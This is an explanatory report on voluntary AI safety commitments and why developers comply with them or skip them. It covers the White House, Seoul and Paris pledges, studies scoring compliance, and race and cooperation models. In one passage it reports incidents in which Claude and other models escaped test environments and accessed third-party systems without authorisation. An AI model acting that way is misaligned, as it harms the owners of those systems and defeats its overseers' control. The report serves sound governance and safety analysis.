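# Getting many AI developers to follow shared safety evaluation methods when nobody can compel them

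## What the shared methods are and what "no binding mechanism" means

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests whether the model can cause serious harm, whether it tends to act against its instructions, or whether its safeguards work. Frontier developers, the companies that train models that are among the most capable, run these tests on their own models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Sometimes an outside assessor, a person or organization independent of the developer, also tests the models. Since 2023, developers and governments have been trying to agree on a shared method, a common set of rules for which models to test, when and how to test them, what thresholds to use, and what to do with the results.

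Most of these agreements are voluntary. A company joins by announcing that it has, and if it later breaks its promise, the agreement gives nobody the power to fine it or hold back its next model. Anyone who has to make such an agreement work therefore needs to know what a test involves and exactly what the companies have promised.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The evaluator first chooses a danger. METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three most common choices were help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. The evaluator then writes a threat model, which describes a plausible path from the AI model to a catastrophe. One path starts with a person who has an undergraduate's knowledge of biology and wants to make a known pathogen but lacks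 the practical know-how.

The tasks stand in for parts of the process of making a pathogen, because nobody can ask test subjects to make one. According to METR, to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic combined trials of how much the model helped novices, attempts to have it automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of biology questions. Other evaluators have biology experts write long questions, then compare the model's answers with experts' answers.

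Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and time. It matters because weak elicitation produces a low score, which can be mistaken for evidence of safety. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score near zero until testers use a version without that training. OpenAI tested such a version of its deep research system and judged it "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

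Scoring can be simple arithmetic. Suppose 20 of 100 novices finish a laboratory planning task with ordinary web search, and 35 of another 100 finish it with the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. With groups of that size, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from 3 points, which would be a trivial danger, to 27, which would be a serious one.

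The evaluator then compares the score with a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which the method requires a safeguard, a delay or a stop. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, in the version of its policy that METR quoted, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Evaluators can't tell from either phrase whether 15 points is enough. The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. If the comparison group can search the web of 2026, which includes AI-written answers, the uplift will probably be smaller even though the model is just as capable.

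The last step is deciding whether to release the model or continue developing it. OpenAI's policy barred the release of a model that reached "High" until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk, and it required safeguards even during development for a model that reached "Critical". Meta's policy was to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

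Tests of a model's behaviour and of its safeguards follow the same steps but use different tasks. An evaluator might test behaviour by giving the model a chance to leave its test environment, and test safeguards by hiring people to try to get past its refusals.

Developers so far share only an outline. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and a passage on elicitation in only seven. The policies also covered different dangers. Cohere, a Canadian developer, wrote its policy around malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, with little on catastrophic risks.

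### Signing, publishing, testing and acting

News reports on AI safety pledges tend to conflate four things a company can do separately. It can sign a pledge. It can publish a safety framework, which is its own policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. It can run the tests. And it can act on the results, which may mean holding back a product it has already paid to build.

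Each step toward compliance is more burdensome than the one before, and some companies stop partway. Sixteen companies promised safety frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, but METR counted only twelve that had published one by December 2025. Nine of those frameworks stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Cohere's stated neither, so Cohere could have released a model after an alarming test result without breaking any halting rule of its own. Compliance, in the strict sense, means doing what the method requires, whereas a signature or a framework is evidence only of what a company intends or thinks it ought to do.

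### The earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would put their models through internal and external security testing before release. Eight more signed that September, and the White House (2024) announced the following July that Apple had signed too. As written, the Seoul commitments went further. Signatories were to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to refrain from developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Governments at Seoul agreed to identify thresholds of severe risk, according to Transformer's *Leaked*, a news report on the draft statement of a later summit.

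In June 2026 President Trump added a government test through an executive order that invites companies to submit their most powerful models for federal testing up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) attributes the cut to calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks. It also describes a classified benchmarking process, focused on cyber capabilities, that determines which models the review covers. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August, but when they were about to brief companies on it, the White House would not say whether it would publish the text. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that a company outside the briefing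 would have to decide whether to opt in to rules it had not seen.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump told federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures.

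The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits". On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates for these layers, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date set on 3 December |
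|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | Announce a process for implementing the controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
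| Internal team | To empower a team to check that controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | To work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To designate an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify | "Aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

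The companies also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices". The text leaves room for later legislation ("it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations"), but the signatories commit to the four layers whether or not a law requires them. The White House's list for the December meeting has SpaceX in place of xAI, which had merged into SpaceX in February.

These dates are the most concrete part of any of the recent pledges, since an outsider can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they are deadlines for setting up teams and committees, not for testing a model, publishing an audit or making a decision about a model, so a company could meet all of them without evaluating any model to a common standard. The Accord contains no technical standards for what the auditor must test and does not identify the auditors, according to National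 Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The task force fills some of that gap. It adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and it can evidently call the companies in and agree deadlines with them, though it is unknown what it could do to a company that missed one.

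### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

The Paris call of 9 November 2026 appears under two titles, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which open with the same words. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattack, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control over AI systems. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and set up ways of shutting the models down.

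If the repository is created, it would let outsiders compare different developers' results, which the Accord does not provide for. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué specified neither a timetable nor sanctions. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said that he had nothing against the content, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

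The prime ministers of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the Paris meeting, but the Turkish broadcaster Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names only six states as signatories, in a list taken from the Canadian prime minister's office: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News also counts Japan as an endorser, but it may have confused attendance with endorsement. Ten companies and four civil society groups also signed. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

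The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, are further from a testing method than either. They grew out of a meeting of AI leaders that he convened in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts policy conferences, ran the confidential talks that followed. The ten principles include statements that prudence at the frontier is common sense, that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and that its benefits and burdens should be fairly shared. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), citing the Guardian, describes a passage that comes closer to a rule. Under it, absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require an international agreement, and anyone who develops dangerous capabilities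 without safeguards must answer for it. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the drafters did not set out to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to fault the Principles for lacking one, but they do not commit anyone to testing.

| Instrument | Who signed | Testing promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, sixteen by July 2024 | Internal and external security tests before release | No designated checker | No penalty |
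| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Tests against thresholds that each company sets in its own framework | No designated checker | No penalty |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No signatories; any developer may opt in | Federal tests up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies | No penalty; the order rules out mandatory licensing |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment; no test standards | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | No penalty, according to National Law Review |
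| Paris call, November 2026 | Six states; Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia; four civil society groups | Evaluation under a common framework still to be built | Independent experts, with access from the developer | No sanctions specified, according to Libnanews |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among others | No specific tests | No designated checker | A general statement that developers must answer for unsafeguarded dangerous capabilities |

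Only Anthropic and OpenAI are on both the Accord's list and the Paris list. The two groups are drawing up standards separately, and neither includes a Chinese developer.

### What "binding" means

A rule is binding if an authority can impose a penalty or block an action whether or not the developer agrees. People often use the word more loosely. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the December dates "binding deadlines" but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor on the same meeting, more accurately describes "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord".

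The gap is only partial, because some laws now bind some developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties against a developer that ignores its own framework. But each developer still chooses its own thresholds, so two companies can both obey the law while holding their models to very different standards. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Under the June order, no US federal agency can require a developer to submit a model for testing before release.

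One danger of having no binding mechanism is that a less careful developer can still build a dangerous model. A developer that has not joined can skip the tests, and a signatory can run them badly. If the careful companies slow down in the meantime, they may only hand the lead to the careless one. The danger is worse with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because its developer cannot recall it once someone finds a flaw.

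The other danger is that alignment, the problem of getting a model to reliably do what its developers intend, is unsolved. This danger would remain even if every developer joined and tested honestly. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into third-party systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, as Mascellino recounts. Under the Accord, companies promise to ensure that their models do not do this. If research fails to produce a way to ensure this, each company will have to choose between waiting, perhaps for years, and deploying a model it knows it cannot fully control. None of the Accord's four layers includes a result at which a company must stop.

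## How well developers have kept earlier voluntary promises

The 2023 White House commitments are the oldest of these promises, and researchers have studied in detail how well companies kept them. The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a document. The White House Accord and the Paris call are too new to have a record of compliance.

### The White House commitments

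*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all sixteen signatories on what they had done by the end of 2024. The commitments fill three pages and don't define what would count as keeping them, so the researchers used phrases taken word for word from the text to write 30 yes-or-no questions, between two and seven for each of the eight commitments. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

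A company earned a point if its own published material showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and policies, and used an AI search tool to find more, but ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. If two people who have studied the text closely disagree on a quarter of the cases, a company and a government official could easily disagree in good faith about whether the company has kept a commitment.

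The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest (13%). Average scores varied even more across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
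| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, is the commitment closest to safety evaluation. Seven of the sixteen companies documented internal red-teaming and eight documented external red-teaming, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered all the risks the commitment lists. Under the commitment to public reporting, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them, but only five reported safety evaluations.

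Model weights are the parameters that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two averages for the commitment to protect weights because they score one company, Palantir, at 0% in their text and 100% in a table. The commitment ranks last on either average.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The two extra months explain little of the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before scoring ended. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, also scored higher, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies.

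The study's main limitation is that it measures disclosure. A company that did the work but did not disclose it scored zero, even though only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Adobe, for instance, wrote that it red-teams its image generator internally but did not make clear which risks it tests for, so it got no point. The low score for securing model weights is hard to interpret because companies have a fair reason to keep some security measures secret. Secrecy is much harder to justify for rewards to outsiders who report flaws, since such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it, yet half of the companies scored zero on that commitment.

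Some scores are probably too high. Anthropic received all four points for watermarking by default because it made no image or audio models. The researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, even though they note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. So the real compliance rate could be above or below 53%.

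### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several did so at the last moment. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay Wildeford wrote at the summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. xAI released only a draft then and published the final version in August.

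*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, missed the deadline and had still published no framework as of November 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two appear to be IBM and Samsung, which signed but are not among the twelve companies whose frameworks the researchers found.

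Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published safety framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, though for Anthropic, at least, that is the company's own description. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs two years after the Seoul summit.

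### What graders found in the frameworks and behind them

A company can keep its promise to publish a framework with a very weak document. Stelling and her co-authors, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and grouped them into four areas with equal weight:

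- how the company identifies risks
- how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, and how it would measure that level
- what safeguards it plans
- who makes the decisions and who checks them

A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that the company did not mention the subject. A company that said it "may consider" a step scored lower than one that said it would take the step.

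Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. None committed to a process for finding kinds of danger that it had not already listed. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54%, well above the current highest score, by adopting the best practice that any company had already promised on each criterion.

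Anthropic's score of 34% measures its framework against a standard that the researchers describe as aspirational. It isn't the share of its promises that Anthropic kept, because the Seoul commitments never asked companies to match the nuclear industry. The researchers read only the frameworks, so they could overrate a company that publishes a strong framework but does little, or underrate one that does more than it publishes. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. The study is now out of date for Anthropic, which in February 2026 replaced the policy that the study graded.

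In an earlier round of its ratings, in 2025, SaferAI put no company above "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both did worse than in the first round in October 2024, but SaferAI had since stopped counting documents other than frameworks, which may explain part of the drop.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their practices as well as their policies. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+.

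| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments, end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: safety framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, July 2026 (points out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
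| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Magic | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | – | 10% | – |
| Z.ai | – | No published framework | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | No published framework | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | – | No published framework | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | No published framework | F (0.33) |

The panel found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under assessment, and almost none had an independent party review its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to its own internal use of the model, and it said that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. That is too late if a model is dangerous inside the company, for instance because it breaks into other systems.

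The index also has weaknesses. The institute relies mostly on public information and cannot verify companies' claims, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. These include whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a grade partly reflects a company's opinions. These choices affect the rankings. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the index but one point behind it in Stelling's study, because Meta's framework contains firmer commitments and DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording.

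### Models released before their safety reports

Developers usually release a new model with a model card or system card, which describes the model and the tests it went through. Three releases in 2025 did not follow this practice.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. In response to criticism, Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, but the card did not mention Google's own safety framework.

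OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. The company said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a card until August. That month it also finalized its framework and left out the specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. On cyber evaluations, according to Stelling and her co-authors, Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The company had therefore released a model that crossed its own proposed limits, and the limits were gone from the final text a month later.

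Google and OpenAI both argued, in effect, that the promise did not apply to the release in question. The White House text left some room for this argument because it covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and did not define an experimental release. xAI had less room to argue this because it had written its own promise to share results. Three cases can't show how often this happens, but they show that a company under pressure to ship can release a model on schedule and delay the report.

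### Two readings of the record

One reading is that promises without penalties fail. Wildeford points out that a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment whenever it likes, with few immediate consequences, and cites Google, which in 2025 removed its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories never produced the one document that anyone could easily check, and only two of the sixteen White House signatories showed red-teaming across all the listed risks. Four leading developers have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices. Of the eight companies graded in both that edition and the 2026 one, four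 received a lower grade in 2026 and only Meta a higher one.

The other reading is that promises spread practices that few companies had before. In 2023, when the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge scored companies' safety policies, Google DeepMind had not yet published a policy on scaling up its models responsibly. Two years later, twelve companies had safety frameworks, more than half of them announced in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks have also become more alike. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they commonly require a company to test a model's capabilities, apply safeguards and then assess the remaining risk. The White House commitments included setting up or joining a forum for safety standards, and four of the companies founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month. Wildeford compares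 this to early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later wrote them into law.

Five companies published frameworks within weeks of each other around the Paris summit, the deadline they had agreed to. This is the best evidence that a promise changed what companies did, because the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the companies may also have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began that August. A deadline also has more influence over when a company publishes a framework than over whether the company follows it.

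Red-teaming is weaker evidence that the White House commitments changed companies' behavior than supporters suggest. Anthropic described its red-teaming methods in 2022, a year before the commitments, so they can at most have spread the practice to other companies. By the end of 2024, nine of the sixteen signatories had not documented any of the internal red-teaming they had promised.

Both readings fit the evidence because none of these studies shows what companies would have done without the promises. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories only once, after they had signed, and did not compare them with companies that never signed. The companies also chose whether to sign, and those that already took safety seriously had less to lose by signing.

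In the 2026 index, the seven Seoul signatories average 1.45 points, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, average 0.67. This gap could easily come from what the top four companies, all signatories, were like before Seoul. Without them, the remaining signatories (xAI, Z.ai and Mistral) average 0.62, slightly less than the two that did not sign. There are too few companies to prove that signing had no effect, and Chinese regulation probably raises the scores of the Chinese companies.

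A better study would score the same practices before and after a promise, in companies that made it and in similar companies that did not. Researchers could do this for the White House Accord if someone records, before its deadlines pass, which companies already have an outside auditor and a team that checks their controls. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord but scored close to its signatories on the 2023 commitments, so they could serve as a rough comparison group.

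## Why a developer would break a method it agrees with

A developer can want every frontier model tested and still gain by skipping the tests on its own models. Testing takes staff, computing power and time, and a rival may use that time to release first. If a model is dangerous, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if everyone kept the rule, but each party expects to do better by breaking it.

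In the simplest version, two developers, A and B, have agreed to follow a shared method. Each either complies or skips the tests. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, in arbitrary units.

| | B complies | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A skips the tests | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to comply with the shared method or skip the tests. If B complies, A gets a payoff of 5 by skipping and 3 by complying. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by complying. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the public, for whom two untested models are probably the worst result.

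Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out what would make compliance rational in a game like this. If A thinks that B will comply with probability p, and S is the payoff for complying alone (0 in the table), A should comply when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

A developer has more reason to comply if it trusts the other developer more (a higher p), gains more when both comply, loses less by complying alone, gains less by skipping alone, or does worse when both skip. With the payoffs above, trust alone doesn't change A's decision, because A does better by skipping even if it is certain that B will comply. But if lost customers and lawsuits cut T from 5 to 2, A should comply when it thinks B is more than 50% likely to comply. So meetings that build trust between companies, like those planned under the White House Accord, help only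 once something else has made skipping less profitable.

### When repeated dealings sustain compliance

Developers release one model after another, so a developer that skips the tests for one model may lose its rival's cooperation on later ones. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today. If both developers always comply, each gets R every period, for a total value of R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

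Now suppose one developer skips the tests every period. Each period the other detects this with probability q, and once it does, both skip for good. The value of skipping, V, is then

V = T + δ[(1 − q)V + qP/(1 − δ)]

The developer takes T now. Next period it is either undetected and in the same position as before, or caught and receiving P from then on. Compliance pays if R/(1 − δ) is at least as large as V, which simplifies to

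δ ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + q(R − P))

The middle column below uses the payoffs from the first table. The last column raises T to 21 to represent a contest in which a developer that skips the tests can win a very large prize.

| Chance of detection each period (q) | Lowest δ that sustains compliance, T = 5 | Lowest δ, T = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

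Ordinary commercial impatience has little effect on compliance. If a period is three months and a developer values next year's profits at 90% of this year's, its δ is about 0.97 per period. With T at 5, a δ that high sustains compliance even when the chance of detection is only 3% per period. But δ also falls if the developer doubts that there will be a next period. If it sees a one-in-five chance each period that the contest will end, δ drops to about 0.78, and compliance then requires at least a 28% chance of detection per period.

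The main objection to this result is that one win may end the contest. A developer whose next model would put it permanently ahead has no later rounds to lose, so no value of q below 1 is certain to restrain it. In 2019, Askell and colleagues regarded a definite finishing line as speculative and thought AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead, although they added that very rapid progress would make it more like a single round. So far, companies have been able to catch up. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that Meta had caught up, a month after its chief executive described delaying a model for safety work. But a developer's restraint depends on what its leaders believe about the future, and some of them may believe that the next model will decide the contest.

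The formula also assumes two equally placed developers, constant payoffs, and that nobody mistakes compliance for a breach. Such mistakes are likely because the pledges are vague. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can keep one misreading from causing escalating distrust. But forgiveness also weakens the punishment, so sustaining compliance requires a higher δ or the better detection that outside checks are meant to provide.

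### Why numbers matter

Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments. If one careless model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the relevant figure is the chance that all of them comply. If each developer complies with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is about 60% for 10 developers (0.95 to the power of 10) and about 36% for 20. For a 90% chance that all 20 comply, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.995.

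Developers are unlikely to behave independently, because they face the same investors, the same customers and often the same government. Suppose that each of 10 developers complies with probability 0.99 in nine years out of ten, when the market is calm, but with probability 0.59 in the tenth, when a race heats up. Each developer still complies 95% of the time on average, but all ten comply about 81% of the time, compared with about 60% if they behaved independently. However, in the bad year about four of the ten skip the tests. This clustering of breaches is better than independent behaviour if a single breach does all the damage. It is worse if the damage grows with the number of breaches, or if the public depends on careful developers to help contain a careless developer's model.

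Some safety frameworks have an escape clause that lets a developer relax a requirement because of what another developer does. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) cites a footnote in a since-replaced version of Anthropic's policy. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached or neared a capability threshold without adequate ones. Such a clause is understandable for a company that fears losing the lead to a careless rival, and it is also the kind of retaliation that the repeated game relies on. But if several companies have one, a single breach can let them all relax their requirements.

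### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a contest that ends when one team wins. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

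A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1, which is total safety. More teams or more enmity therefore reduce safety, while a higher μ increases it because shortcuts then matter less than skill.

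The chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The surprising result is that more information makes the race more dangerous. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes few precautions if the runner-up is close behind. In 2013 the researchers thought real teams knew almost nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish benchmark scores, so the bottom row is probably closest to today's conditions.

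This finding is a problem for any shared method that publishes results, as the Paris call promises to do, because the results also show each developer how close its rivals are. But the finding concerns information about capability, and information about precautions can have the opposite effect, because companies that can see each other testing have more reason to trust each other. The model leaves this out because its teams play once and cannot make an agreement or punish anyone for breaking it. It shows how bad a race can get without an agreement, but its percentages are not forecasts.

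### What environmental treaties suggest

Countries that share a sea or an atmosphere have the same problem as the two developers, and no court can force them to keep a treaty. Their agreements have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member stays because leaving would make it worse off. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett (1995) works through an example with ten identical countries. Every country benefits from the total cut in pollution but pays for its own cut, and that cost rises with the square of the cut. Members choose their cuts to maximize their joint benefit, while each outsider maximizes only its own.

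| Members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Only three countries stay in the treaty. A fourth country's benefit would fall from 6,200 to 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out. A member that left would still get 4,600. The treaty achieves about 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

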